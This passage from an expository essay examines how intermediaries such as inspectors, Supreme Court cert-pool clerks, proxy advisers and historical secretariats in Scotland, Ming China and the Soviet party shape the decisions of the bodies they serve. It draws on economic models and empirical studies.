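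Suppose each operator has a safety certificate graded from 1 to 5, with all grades equally common, and can choose whether to show it to the board. If nobody did, the board would assume the average grade of 3, so operators with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The board would then infer that the silent operators had a 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs too. The average for the rest would fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would follow. Only operators with a 1 would have nothing to gain from disclosing, and their silence would identify them. The board could therefore learn every grade without ordering anyone to disclose, as long as it assumed the worst of anyone who kept quiet.

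Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people reason this way. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess. Theory predicts that senders will reveal every number except perhaps the lowest. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones.

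Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to do. These expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much each sender withheld. Receivers also mostly acted on their stated beliefs, but many of them believed too readily that the information they had not seen was favourable, unless they got repeated feedback. A real board seldom gets such feedback. Its members may hear about a concealed defect when a train fails to stop, but if nothing goes wrong, they never learn that they were wrong about what was left out.

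The reasoning also fails if some people are silent because they have nothing to show. Suppose half the operators have never been inspected and so hold no certificate. If the operators with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average for the whole silent group is about 2.6. An operator with a 2 then does better by staying silent, while one with a 3 still shows its certificate. The board can no longer pick out the worst operators, and if it assumed the worst of every silent one, it would mostly be punishing operators that nobody had inspected.

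### An inspector who can be bought

A board that sends its own inspector faces the same ambiguity, since an inspector who reports no defect may have found none or may have agreed to keep quiet about one. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986 with a model of a principal, an agent and a supervisor who watches the agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof about the agent and can hide it, but he cannot invent it.

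If a defect would cost the operator a fine of £100,000, the operator would pay the inspector up to that amount to hide the proof. The board can prevent this by offering the inspector at least as much to hand the proof over. In Tirole's model, the principal does best by setting rewards so that collusion is never profitable. No bribe is then paid, but the possibility of one still makes supervision more expensive, an effect that an auditor looking only for signs of corruption would miss.

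Heavier fines deter operators more, but they also make the problem worse by raising the amount an operator would pay the inspector to stay silent. If the board halved the fine, it could also halve the reward, but operators would then have less reason to maintain their brakes. In practice, favours such as the prospect of a job are usually worth less to the inspector than they cost the operator, so a smaller reward might be enough. A board that pays a flat salary with no reward has to rely on the inspector's conscience or fear of discovery.

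### More than anyone can read

Grossman and Milgrom's listener can make the speaker reveal the truth partly because reading takes her no effort. In the overloaded agencies that Wagner describes, an operator can hide bad news by disclosing everything, because the staff can't read it all.

Suppose an operator has ten damning incident reports among 1,000. If the board reads 200 of them at random, it has an 11 per cent chance of missing all ten. If the operator adds 9,000 truthful reports of broken seats and late departures, and the board still reads only 200, that chance rises to 82 per cent. The operator has withheld nothing, so a rule of assuming the worst about withheld information does not help the board.

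According to Wagner, some of the legal doctrines that encourage such flooding were meant to make official decisions transparent, but they have left many of those decisions obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

The conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, available online from the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, is more hopeful about the same procedures. It lists public comment on proposed rules, judicial review and the press among the regulatory system's defences. Both views could be right about different rules. Public comment is a good defence when it brings an agency a few facts that the industry would have left out, but it works poorly when those facts arrive with 9,000 others.

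### Why a board might choose not to check

In these models the board's own knowledge is fixed, but Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, let the board choose how hard to look for information. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board with formal authority can always overrule its staff, but if it knows nothing about the alternatives, it will approve the staff's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the staff real authority.

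In their model, the board's efforts give it a probability *E* of discovering what every possible project is worth, and the staff's efforts give it a probability *e*. An informed board picks its own favourite, worth *B*. An uninformed board approves the staff's favourite, if the staff has found one. This is worth α*B* to the board on average, where α measures how closely the two sides' interests agree. If neither side learns anything, nothing happens. Before counting the cost of its own effort, the board can expect

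*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The staff's reward for research is the chance to get its own way, and a well-informed board takes that chance away. As a result, *e* falls as *E* rises, so more checking does not always help, although it would if *e* stayed the same.

The loss can outweigh the gain. Suppose *B* is 100, and the staff's probability of finding a project is 0.9 if the board never checks, falling in proportion as the board checks more. If the staff's favourite is worth 90 per cent of the best project to the board, a board that never checks can expect 81. A board that checks enough to have a 30 per cent chance of being informed can expect only about 70, before counting its own time. If the staff's favourite is worth only 40 per cent, the same checking raises the board's expected value from 36 to 48. A board should therefore check more when the staff's aims differ from its own, but partial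 checking can leave it worse off when it has good reason to trust the staff.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss may want to be overloaded. In their model, the best number of subordinates is always so large that, if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, the loss from spreading her attention thinner would exceed the gain from adding one more. Her subordinates can then trust that she will be too busy to interfere. They add in a footnote that the subordinates wouldn't believe her if she merely promised to spend her time on leisure.

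This argument applies to staff who look for new ideas. Aghion and Tirole contrast this case with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer checking always improves behavior. An oversight body faces both situations. It can reduce its staff's initiative by interfering in how they investigate, but that risk gives it no reason to relax its checks on an operator who may be forging maintenance logs.

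Some boards' failure to check is less deliberate. Delay does more harm when a decision is urgent, so the boss checks less carefully and is more likely to approve whatever is proposed. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a thesis if they took no interest in it before receiving it. They also consider several bosses who share the benefit of a good decision equally. Each has less reason to do the reading, and unless the burden of extra effort rises very steeply, the group ends up knowing less than one boss would. A board of nine may therefore be easier to steer than a single commissioner, even if all nine members want the same thing.

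The staff can also make checking harder by withholding files that it knows would shorten the board's own inquiry. Sharing them makes the board more likely to find its own favourite project. The staff gains from this only if that project would give it a larger share of its best possible result than it could expect from its own search, so it withholds the files when the two sides' interests are far apart. A board that can overrule its staff may therefore receive less information than one that cannot, because in the basic model an independent staff always gains from a better-informed board.

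### When listening does harm

A listener can always ignore advice, so on average it cannot leave her worse off than no advice would if she is rational, understands how it came about and can read it without spending time or effort. The operator's test left the board no better or worse off, and the exaggerating staff left it much better off.

In a review of research on persuasion, Kamenica (2019) explicitly states the condition that the decision-maker knows how the information was generated. The effect of misunderstanding this depends largely on whether the adviser wants the same decision in every case or a decision slightly different from the decision-maker's own choice in each case. If the board took every pass as proof of safety, the operator would design a test that all 100 systems passed, and the board would be right about 30 instead of 70. But a board that took the exaggerating staff's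 figures at face value would do better than one that allowed for the exaggeration. It would respond 0.1 too strongly every time, for a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.031. It would do worse than a board that ignored the staff only if the gap between the board's and the staff's aims exceeded about 0.29.

Aghion and Tirole's board does less checking of its own when it has a capable staff, and it is right to do so if it has judged the staff's interests correctly. If it overestimates α, it learns less for itself and relies on proposals that are worth less than it thinks. It could correct the mistake by comparing some of those proposals with the alternatives, or by hearing a rival adviser with different aims, but a board that trusts its staff sees little reason to do either.

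## Statistical studies of law clerks and proxy advisers

Researchers have enough recommendations and votes to study two real intermediaries statistically: the law clerks who screen cases for the United States Supreme Court and the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, as with the safety board that adopts 97 of its staff's 100 recommendations.

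### One memo for most of the court

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. The losing party in a lower court files a petition for certiorari, a request for review, and the court hears the case if four of the nine justices vote to take it. *Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Blake, Hacker and Hopwood, 2015) reports that over five recent terms the justices disposed of about 7,800 petitions a year and granted 76.

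Until 1972, each justice's office reviewed every petition. That October, with the docket above 4,000 cases, five justices began to share the work through the "cert pool". The court assigns each petition at random to one of the participating offices, where a single clerk, usually only a few years out of law school, writes a memo for all of them. According to *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* (Palmer 2001), a memo runs from two to twenty pages. It sets out the legal issues, the facts, the lower court's opinion and each side's arguments, and ends with the clerk's view on whether to hear the case. A clerk in each of the other offices then marks up the memo for that office's justice. If no justice asks to discuss a petition, the court denies it without a vote.

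The pool had six members by 1984 and eight by 1991. Samuel Alito left it in 2008, and Neil Gorsuch chose not to join when he came to the court in 2017. The members keep formal authority over every petition, but critics fear that real authority has passed to the clerks. Any member can check a memo by opening the petition, though a justice who did this for all 7,800 petitions would gain nothing from the pool. Checking a single memo may not take long. John Paul Stevens, who stayed out, wrote in his memoirs that he could usually judge a case faster by glancing at the original papers than by reading the memo.

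### How often the justices follow the memo

Published rates of agreement range from about half to more than 98 per cent, mainly because researchers have counted different petitions. Palmer used Justice Lewis Powell's papers to study cases the court had agreed to hear. In the 1972 to 1974 terms, clerks clearly recommended a grant in only 24 per cent of these cases and made no recommendation in 47 per cent. By 1984 and 1985, the clerks' memos had a separate section for the recommendation. Clerks then favoured a grant in 51 per cent of the 296 cases granted, opposed it in 24 per cent, and in nearly all the rest suggested another step, such as asking for the government's views. Palmer concludes that the memos served as summaries and did not screen cases out.

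The evidence cannot support the second half of that conclusion. Powell had destroyed his records of the petitions that the court denied, so Palmer could see the cases that the justices granted against a clerk's recommendation, but not those they denied on a clerk's recommendation. The figures would look the same even if the pool's recommendations had led the court to deny many deserving cases.

David Stras, a law professor and former clerk, counted both kinds by reading about 20,000 memos in Justice Harry Blackmun's papers from the 1984, 1985, 1991 and 1992 terms. *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says*, an article in the ABA Journal, reports that the court and the pool disagreed in 1.46 per cent of cases in the two earlier terms and 0.86 per cent in the two later ones.

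Much of this close agreement is unsurprising, because the court denies almost every petition. Stras told SCOTUSblog, in *"Ask the Author" with David Stras*, that the clerks recommended granting about 70 per cent as many petitions as the court granted. In 1984 and 1985 they recommended granting 2.5 per cent of petitions, so the court must have granted roughly 3.6 per cent. A clerk who wrote "deny" on every petition without reading it would have agreed with the court more than 96 per cent of the time. The clerks did better than that, but most of their agreement with the justices was on petitions that nobody would have granted.

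In those two terms, the justices also took 35 cases that the clerk had advised against taking and in which the lower courts were not in conflict. Most were minor criminal or employment matters, but one concerned an Air Force rule that stopped a serviceman from wearing a yarmulke.

*Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting Process* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) examined petitions from the 1986 to 1993 terms that at least one justice wanted to discuss. These petitions are a harder test of clerks' influence because the hopeless ones have been removed. The justices followed the clerk's recommendation in 75 per cent of about 9,500 individual votes, according to Frost's summary in *Academic highlight*.

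### Advice or shared judgment

The court's Rule 10 lists reasons for taking a case, above all a conflict between lower courts on a point of law. A competent clerk who applies the rule will often reach the same answer as a competent justice, so agreement between them does not show that the clerk influenced the justice. To show influence, a researcher has to find out how the justices would have voted if given different advice.

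Palmer compared votes from before and after the pool began. If the shared memo influenced the justices who read it, they should have started to vote together more often. Among granted cases, the share in which all five members voted the same way rose from 32 per cent before they formed the pool to 41 per cent afterwards. But the share in which at least four of the five agreed, enough votes to take a case, fell from 74 to 71 per cent. By 1984 and 1985 it was 64 per cent, even with a sixth member. The comparison gives little sign of a bloc, though it again leaves out every petition the court denied.

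Palmer also found 29 cases in those two later terms in which the clerk recommended a grant, at least four pool members voted for it, and every justice outside the pool voted against. Palmer calls this "a mere 10%" of the cases granted, but it means that the pool's votes alone put 29 cases on the docket. The memo may not explain these votes, since the pool's members were also mostly on one side of the court's ideological divide.

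Black and Boyd (2012), in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, tried to control for how each justice was inclined to vote before reading any advice. They estimated the strength of each petition from features such as a conflict between courts, then tested whether the clerk's recommendation still made a difference. They found that it sometimes did, depending on the strength of the petition, the direction of the advice and how close the clerk and justice were ideologically. For petitions of middling strength, about 27 per cent of the sample, a justice was 20 per cent less likely to follow a recommendation to grant if it came from an ideologically distant clerk. For clearly strong or weak petitions, ideological distance made no significant difference.

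The later study with Bryan also found that justices preferred grant recommendations from like-minded offices, and that they followed their own clerks most of all. This is reasonable, because when a conservative justice's clerk urges the court to hear a case, a liberal justice can't easily tell whether the legal question is important or the clerk is hoping for a conservative ruling. She has less reason to worry about a clerk who wants roughly what she wants, which fits Calvert's argument that a biased adviser can be the more useful one. Blackmun evidently cared about the source of a recommendation. *SCOTUS on Cert* (Wallander 2014), a dissertation based on Blackmun's papers, reports that he had his clerks note on each memo which justice its author worked for, where the author had studied law and which judge the author had served before.

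Shared judgment would produce much the same pattern, because two people with similar politics tend to want the same cases heard even if neither reads the other's writing. Black and Boyd's estimate of the justice's inclination removes some of this overlap, but it cannot include everything that both clerk and justice noticed in a petition.

Wallander looked for a justice who voted without relying on the clerks' memos. Stevens was outside the pool, and told Wallander in a letter that he had looked at some pool memos over the years but that they played no part in his normal work. If shared judgment explained all the agreement between clerks and justices, the clerk's recommendation should predict Stevens's votes as well as it predicts the votes of justices in the pool. After controlling for the features of the case, Wallander found that a recommendation to grant raised the chance of a vote to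 grant by about three percentage points for Blackmun and for William Rehnquist, and by one for Antonin Scalia. These effects are larger than they sound, because only about three petitions in a hundred succeeded. Wallander found no significant effect for Stevens.

This comparison is clever but inconclusive. An effect did appear for Stevens when Wallander left conflicts between courts out of the calculation. For the pool members, the effect was no longer statistically significant once he removed memos by each justice's own clerks. When the calculation included both the pool memo and the notes of Blackmun's own clerk, Blackmun's votes followed the notes. The justices may therefore have relied mainly on the clerks they had chosen themselves, who are also the most likely to think as they do.

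Most of this research concerns the recommendation at the end of the memo. The influence of the summary above it is harder to detect. Wallander found that the court was more likely to take a case if the memo named judges from the lower courts, and more likely still if it named several. But a clerk has more judges to name when several have written opinions on a case, so the justices may have been responding to the case rather than to the clerk's account of it.

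Omissions from a memo are even harder to study. Blake and colleagues record a conflict between courts if the clerk alleges one. If a clerk overlooked a real conflict, the data would classify the petition as weak, and a justice who rejected it because of the omission would appear to have agreed with the clerk on the merits.

### Clerks in their first summer

Blake and colleagues used the timing of petitions, which can change a clerk's advice without changing the petition. New clerks arrive in July, get a few days of training and start on the petitions that have come in over the summer, often with no guidance from their justice. The justices consider all these petitions at a single meeting in late September, the Long Conference. In the 2008 to 2012 terms, they granted 0.6 per cent of petitions there, compared with 1.1 per cent at other meetings. Parties have little control over when a lower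 court rules against them, so summer petitions should be about as strong as the rest.

One explanation is that the justices become numb to petitions because there are so many. Another is that nervous clerks recommend denial because it is safer for them. A justice who follows that advice will seldom think about the case again, but if the court takes a case on a clerk's advice and then has to dismiss it as unsuitable, everyone knows which clerk recommended it. Some former clerks instead remembered that every case seemed worth hearing at first.

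The researchers drew 2,000 petitions at random from the 1987 to 1993 terms and kept the 1,179 that suited their measures. They matched petitions considered at the Long Conference with similar ones from the rest of the year. Clerks recommended some favourable action on 7.7 per cent of petitions overall, and the summer timing of the Long Conference petitions lowered this rate by 2.8 percentage points, or 36 per cent.

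The gap is much smaller in the raw figures. At the Long Conference, clerks favoured 15 of 204 petitions (7.4 per cent). Nearly all of the estimated effect therefore comes from the matching. This implies that the summer petitions were stronger than the others, although the researchers assume that strength does not vary with the season. The effect also disappeared when they graded recommendations on a four-step scale instead of sorting them into favourable and unfavourable. The direction of the effect fits what clerks and Stevens have said about caution, but the 36 per cent estimate is not robust.

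Blake and colleagues estimated that bolder clerks would have favoured about five more of the summer petitions. By comparing similar petitions, they also estimated that a favourable recommendation raised the chance of a grant by 71 percentage points. On these figures, the court would have taken between three and four more cases than the 24 it took. They describe this as a 16 per cent worse chance for summer petitioners, but the chance was about 13 per cent lower than it would have been with just under 28 grants. The 71 points may also partly reflect merits that both clerk and justice saw, in which case the recommendation itself had a smaller effect. The justices seem to have corrected for some of the clerks' caution, because they granted 24 petitions when the clerks had favoured only 15, at least nine of them against advice.

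Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2017), in *Influence and Ideology in the American Judiciary*, study votes on cases the court has already agreed to hear. They measure clerks' ideology by their political donations and use the timing of hiring to separate a clerk's effect from the justice's own views. They find that clerks influence votes, especially in prominent cases and when the justices are closely divided, and attribute this to persuasion. Justices deciding such cases have usually read the briefs and heard argument, so their clerks' influence cannot depend mainly on the justices not having seen the record.

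### Advice to shareholders

A large investment fund may own shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold their annual meetings within the same few months. Proxy advisers study the items on each ballot and recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have most of the American market. When ISS opposes a company's executive pay plan, the plan usually gets fewer votes, but ISS tends to oppose plans that shareholders would have disliked anyway.

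Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016) avoided this problem by using one of ISS's rules. In 2010 and 2011, ISS compared each company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with the median for its industry. A company below the median on both measures received closer scrutiny, which made a negative recommendation more likely. A company a tenth of a percentage point below the median hardly differs from one a tenth above it, so its shareholders have no special reason to be angrier. If their support still drops at the median, ISS is the likely cause.

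Because the rule only changed the odds of a negative recommendation, Malenko and Shen had to scale up the drop in support to estimate the effect of each one. If companies just below the line were, say, 20 points more likely to receive a negative recommendation and got 5 points less support on average, each extra negative recommendation would have reduced support by 25 points. Their actual estimate was also about 25 percentage points. This is firmer evidence of influence than anything in the research on the clerks' pool, although it applies directly only to votes about pay at companies near the line in the two years studied. Those votes are advisory and typically pass with around 90 per cent support, so a pay plan could usually still pass with 25 points less.

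More recent work suggests that some of this influence involves no reading. John Matsusaka and Chong Shu examined the votes of American mutual funds and found that by 2021 about a fifth of the funds voted mechanically with ISS. This apparently complete delegation may be sensible for a fund that has compared ISS's policy with its own aims, particularly if it holds too few shares to affect the result.

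In a model by Andrey Malenko, Nadya Malenko and Chester Spatt, a proxy adviser that sells research earns more when votes are close, because shareholders then value information more. The adviser therefore writes unbiased reports but slants its recommendations against the side more likely to win. This harms funds that copy the recommendations but not those that read the reports. The model describes an incentive and is not evidence that ISS or Glass Lewis acts on it.

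### Moved votes and captured bodies

A measured effect on votes does not establish capture, because a recommendation can change a vote for the better, and capture requires a lasting shift away from the body's mandate. For the Supreme Court, the obvious benchmark is Rule 10, its published criteria for taking cases, and the clerks may follow it more strictly than the justices do. Stras found that the clerks gave great weight to conflicts between courts, but the 35 cases that the justices took against the clerks' advice involved no such conflict. Following that advice in all 35 would arguably have brought the justices closer to their own criteria.

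The strongest evidence for a harmful shift concerns the number of cases the court hears. As the pool grew from six justices to eight, the clerks' rate of recommending a grant fell from 2.5 to 1.4 per cent, and the court's docket shrank. Individual clerks soon leave, but each new group has the same reason to be cautious. Stras thinks the pool may have contributed to the decline. He also lists other possible causes, including new justices, less litigation by the government and a 1988 law that ended most of the appeals the court had to hear.

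Shareholders have no equivalent of Rule 10, but most want their shares to be worth more. David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal reported in 2015 that many companies changed their pay plans before the vote to suit proxy advisers' known policies, and that share prices reacted negatively to these changes. This comes closer to evidence of capture than any count of votes, because it suggests that the shareholders the advice is meant to serve lost money. A count of recommendations would also miss this influence, since a board that changes its plan in advance may never receive a negative recommendation.

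American politicians have acted as though the harm were established. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when their advice rests on non-financial grounds such as environmental or social goals, but a federal judge blocked its enforcement against ISS and Glass Lewis before it took effect. In July of that year an appeals court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, could not apply its stricter rules on soliciting votes to paid voting advice. In December President Trump issued an executive order in which he accused the two firms of using their power to advance political agendas and told federal agencies to review the rules and investigate possible breaches of competition law. The advisers reply that clients choose which voting policy to apply and can still vote as they like.

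Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations and would tailor its advice to each client. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm was dropping proxy advisers altogether and would use its own AI system to help analyse shareholder votes at American companies.

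## Secretariats and committees that came to steer the bodies they served

Historians of a parliament or an imperial court seldom have enough decisions on record for statistics like those on law clerks and proxy advisers, so they rely on letters, minutes and the few recorded votes. They learn most from occasions when a deciding body and its intermediary openly wanted different things. Critics have accused four intermediaries in particular of steering the bodies they served: a committee of the old Scottish Parliament, the Grand Secretariat of Ming China, the Secretariat of the Soviet Communist Party, and the United Nations officials who ran the peacekeeping mission in Rwanda. Specialists have disputed or qualified the charge in every case.

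### Scotland's Lords of the Articles

Until Scotland united with England in 1707, its Parliament sat as a single chamber. Its members belonged to "estates": the clergy, the nobles, the commissioners of the royal burghs (towns with a royal charter) and, from 1587, commissioners elected by the lesser landowners of each shire. Laws needed the approval of the whole house, but a committee called the Lords of the Articles vetted and drafted them first. The committee dates from the late fourteenth century, when, according to *Officers of State and Representation in the pre-modern Scottish Parliament*, the crown was weak. An act of 1587 gave each estate the same number of seats on it, and by 1617 each usually had eight. Eight officers of state, the king's senior ministers, brought the total to 40.

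Terry (1905), in *The Scottish Parliament*, describes the committee at its height as the only way business could reach the house. In 1617 the estates chose its members on 17 June, it met every day until 28 June, and the house then ratified all the committee's work in one day. Terry doubts that ordinary members had more than the barest notion of what they were approving. He also suspects that most were content, because the committee's work meant they had to attend only briefly.

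The crown gained control of the committee through the election of its members. In 1612 the king's Secretary told the estates whom James VI wanted, and they accepted his list with some changes. In 1621 the earl of Melros reported to James that all but one of the members came from "a private roll" of men well disposed to the king. In 1633 the nobles chose eight bishops, the bishops chose eight nobles, and the two estates together chose the members for the shires and burghs. Parliament made the committee optional in 1640, during its revolt against Charles I, but the committee returned with the monarchy, and an act of June 1663 revived the 1633 procedure. In practice the crown now had more control, because only the 16 bishops and nobles already elected chose the other 16 members.

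The king appointed every bishop, so it hardly mattered which eight bishops the nobles chose, and the bishops could choose nobles who suited him. *An Account of the Affairs of Scotland* (1689), a pamphlet written to defend the policy of the next king, William, concedes that the crown had in effect picked the whole committee. The shires and burghs had no vote even for their own representatives on it. The committee had also begun to treat its rejections as final, so the proposals it rejected never reached the house. By 1685, according to Mann's *Inglorious revolution* (2003), all eight nobles on the committee also sat on the Privy Council, the king's executive.

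It is harder to show that the committee changed what Parliament decided. In 1621 the crown wanted a new tax on interest payments and approval for the Five Articles of Perth, which brought Anglican-style ceremonies into Scottish worship. Brown, Mann and Tanner, in an online history also called *The Scottish Parliament*, say that ministers took great care in choosing the committee. They still met determined opposition inside it, and between 48 and 51 votes went against them in the full house. A rare list of who voted which way survives. *The Scottish parliament of 1621* (Goodare, 1995) uses it to show an ideological split between "court" and "country". It also corrects earlier totals, which had counted a shire's commissioners separately although each shire had one vote. Members who opposed the king in such numbers clearly knew what they were voting on. But both measures passed, and the list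 can't show what the house would have done if its members could have proposed their own.

Later research has found much more debate in Parliament, at least before 1633, than Robert Rait and other early twentieth-century historians believed there was. They thought Parliament merely approved what the king's committee put before it. In *Uncovering the Legislative Process in the Parliaments of James VI*, MacDonald used draft bills to reconstruct the process and found that bills could be significantly amended even when the crown had sponsored them. Mann points out that the committee made up about a quarter of the house on average, too many people to all hold the same view, and that the estates often met separately to discuss its business.

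Brown and colleagues regard the committee as essential to royal control but "at best an imperfect tool" for it. They also suggest that the crown found it easier to manage conventions of estates than parliament, though these assemblies, which met mainly to grant taxes, had no such committee. This weakens the case that the committee itself gave the king his influence. But until 1643 the king could choose whom to summon to a convention, which may explain why conventions were more compliant.

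Even a hand-picked committee could resist. In 1686 James VII, a Catholic, wanted toleration for other Catholics. His draft act passed the Lords of the Articles only by a small majority. Most of the clergy on the committee opposed it, even though appointing them was how he controlled the committee. The session ended without the act. Mann adds that since the 1660s the house had voted on acts one by one, so the crown also had to win over members outside the committee, which it did partly by bribery.

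After James fled, the estates declared the committee "a great grievance" in April 1689. William offered to let each estate elect its own members, replace them monthly and take up anything the committee had rejected, but the estates refused to have any permanent committee. The pamphlet replied that the king needed some part in preparing laws because a single chamber could pass one at one sitting, and everybody knew "what Advantage may be made in the Framing and Wording of an Act". But the session of 1689 ended without money for the army, and William gave way. Parliament abolished the committee on 8 May 1690 and took the right to appoint whatever committees it liked. Ministers could attend these but not vote.

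Mann attributes this result partly to falling attendance among the nobles. Fifty-seven attended in the spring of 1689 but only 35 that summer, when the king's representative most needed their support for a compromise. The change lasted. After 1702 members suspected the crown of packing the new committees as well, and tended to handle business in the full house.

### The Grand Secretariat of Ming China

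A Ming emperor needed nobody's consent and could overrule any official. After the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister, more than 3,000 matters reached him in eight days of 1384, according to the court's chronicle. He appointed a few scholars, the grand secretaries, to advise him and help with documents. They held a middling rank and had no authority over the ministries.

The secretaries began to attach draft replies to incoming reports regularly in the 1420s and 1430s. The practice became routine after 1435, when a boy of seven came to the throne and his grandmother, who supervised the government, relied on three experienced secretaries. Even adult emperors often left others to write the approvals. Liu Ruoyu, a palace eunuch who wrote an account of the court in the early seventeenth century, says that the emperor answered a few documents a day in his own hand. Eunuchs copied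 the secretaries' drafts in red on to the rest. The secretaries in turn depended on these eunuchs, who carried their papers to and from the emperor. A secretary whose draft came back altered could not easily tell who had changed it.

The secretaries' influence peaked under Zhang Juzheng, who led the government from 1572 to 1582. The Wanli Emperor was eight when he came to the throne, Zhang was his tutor, and the chief eunuch was Zhang's ally. According to Ray Huang's *1587, A Year of No Significance* (1981), Zhang had no formal power to give orders, so he wrote privately to officials he trusted and suggested what they should propose. When their proposals reached the palace, he drafted the emperor's approval. The official papers therefore showed officials making proposals and the emperor approving them.

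The best evidence that Zhang had changed decisions is their reversal after his death. The emperor confiscated the Zhang family's property, and the court removed many of Zhang's appointees and abandoned the strict deadlines he had imposed on officials. If the emperor had wanted these policies himself, he would have had little reason to drop them when their draftsman died. But he was 18 by then and had been a child when most of them began, so the reversal may partly reflect his growing up.

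Adult emperors usually won when they openly disagreed with their secretaries. In 1521 Yang Tinghe, the senior grand secretary, helped put the late emperor's 13-year-old cousin on the throne. He then insisted that the boy, the Jiajing Emperor, honour his dead uncle as his father in court ritual. Yang refused to draft the orders that the emperor wanted, and left office in 1524. The emperor got his way and had protesting officials flogged, killing more than a dozen. John Dardess follows the rest of the reign in *Four Seasons* (2016), through the careers of four chief grand secretaries. Jiajing was not easy to steer, even though he gave up regular audiences and seldom met his officials. He had one of the four executed in 1548 and dismissed another in 1562.

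Historians therefore disagree about whether the senior grand secretary was a chief minister in all but name. The scholar Huang Zongxi, writing in the 1660s after the dynasty had fallen, thought he was not. He compared the secretaries to clerks who wrote up replies whose substance came from inside the palace, and considered the eunuchs the real chief ministers. This is a partisan judgement from a man whose father had died in prison under a eunuch's regime. But it identifies a weakness in the claim that the draft became the decision. The claim assumes that whoever wrote the draft also chose the answer, which seems right for Zhang but wrong for much of Jiajing's reign.

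A draft also has no effect if nobody acts on it. From the late 1580s the Wanli Emperor, at odds with his officials over the succession, left many reports unanswered and many posts vacant. His secretaries could keep drafting replies, but they couldn't change the default, which was that nothing happened.

The Grand Secretariat outlived the Ming. Emperors of the next dynasty, the Qing, invited selected officials to send them sealed reports that the secretaries did not see. From about 1730 a smaller group, later called the Grand Council, handled the most important of these reports, leaving the Grand Secretariat with routine business. *Monarchs and Ministers* (1991), Beatrice Bartlett's history of the Grand Council, shows how it in turn grew from a few trusted assistants into the centre of the government.

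### Stalin's Secretariat

Authority in the Soviet Communist Party formally ran upwards. Members elected delegates to a party congress, and the congress elected a Central Committee. The Central Committee chose the Politburo, which decided policy, and two administrative bodies, the Orgburo and the Secretariat. In April 1922 the Central Committee made Joseph Stalin, already a member of the Politburo, general secretary. His staff collected papers for Politburo meetings, circulated the agenda, sent out the decisions and assigned party workers to posts across the country. They made about 10,000 assignments in the following year.

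The American historian Robert Daniels called the result a "circular flow of power". The Secretariat influenced who became party secretary in a province, and that secretary influenced which delegates the province sent to the congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which confirmed the general secretary in office. If every step worked, Stalin's nominal superiors owed their positions to him. This route to influence differs from a clerk's or an adviser's because he did not need to mislead them.

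Other leaders noticed early how much power Stalin had gathered. In December 1922 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a warning about it, and soon afterwards he proposed removing Stalin as general secretary. In 1923 Grigory Zinoviev and Nikolai Bukharin, both senior leaders, complained that Stalin was settling matters without them. As a compromise, the Central Committee gave them and Leon Trotsky places on the Orgburo so they could watch the appointments. They rarely attended its meetings, which dealt with a long list of dull personnel questions.

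The voting record fits Daniels's account. In the winter of 1923–24 Trotsky's supporters won considerable support in Moscow party cells, but they had only three of the 128 voting delegates at the national conference in January. At the congress of December 1925, Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev openly challenged Stalin and lost by 559 votes to 65. Their support came almost entirely from Leningrad, where Zinoviev ran the party organisation. Whoever controlled the local organisation evidently had great influence over the choice of delegates, but this also means that the central Secretariat had not controlled Leningrad.

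Stalin's influence over the Politburo's own agenda is harder to separate from ordinary alliances. From 1924, all its members except Trotsky, along with one ally from outside it, met privately before the official sessions and agreed what to decide. Trotsky then faced a settled majority on matters that were formally still open. This was very effective agenda control, but the majority used it against a minority, and Zinoviev and Kamenev took part until they fell out with Stalin.

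James Harris, in a chapter of *Stalin: A New History* (2005), doubts that power over appointments explains Stalin's rise. Using party archives that opened around the end of the Soviet Union, he describes a Secretariat overwhelmed by requests for staff. It often knew little about the people it was assigning and could not have selected thousands of them for personal loyalty. Harris argues that provincial secretaries supported Stalin because they faced constant challenges from local rivals, and the Secretariat tended to back whoever held the post. The opposition wanted freer elections inside the party, which threatened the secretaries' jobs.

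Congress votes would be lopsided under either explanation, so the totals cannot show which is right. Harris's explanation has the advantage of accounting for secretaries whom Stalin had not chosen. Under it, the Secretariat still had considerable influence, but as a protector of officials with interests of their own. Policy also mattered, because many party members found Stalin's promise to build socialism in one country more attractive than waiting for revolution abroad. Many also disliked Trotsky.

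The secretaries who had helped to suppress contested elections later had no means of removing Stalin. The police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress, most of them during the terror of 1937 and 1938. By then the Politburo seldom met formally, and Stalin settled most questions with a few associates. The top secretary's post remained important after he died in 1953. When most of the party's top leaders tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, he appealed to the Central Committee, which included many provincial secretaries promoted while he was first secretary, and it kept him in office. The party's leader held that post until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

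### The United Nations and Rwanda

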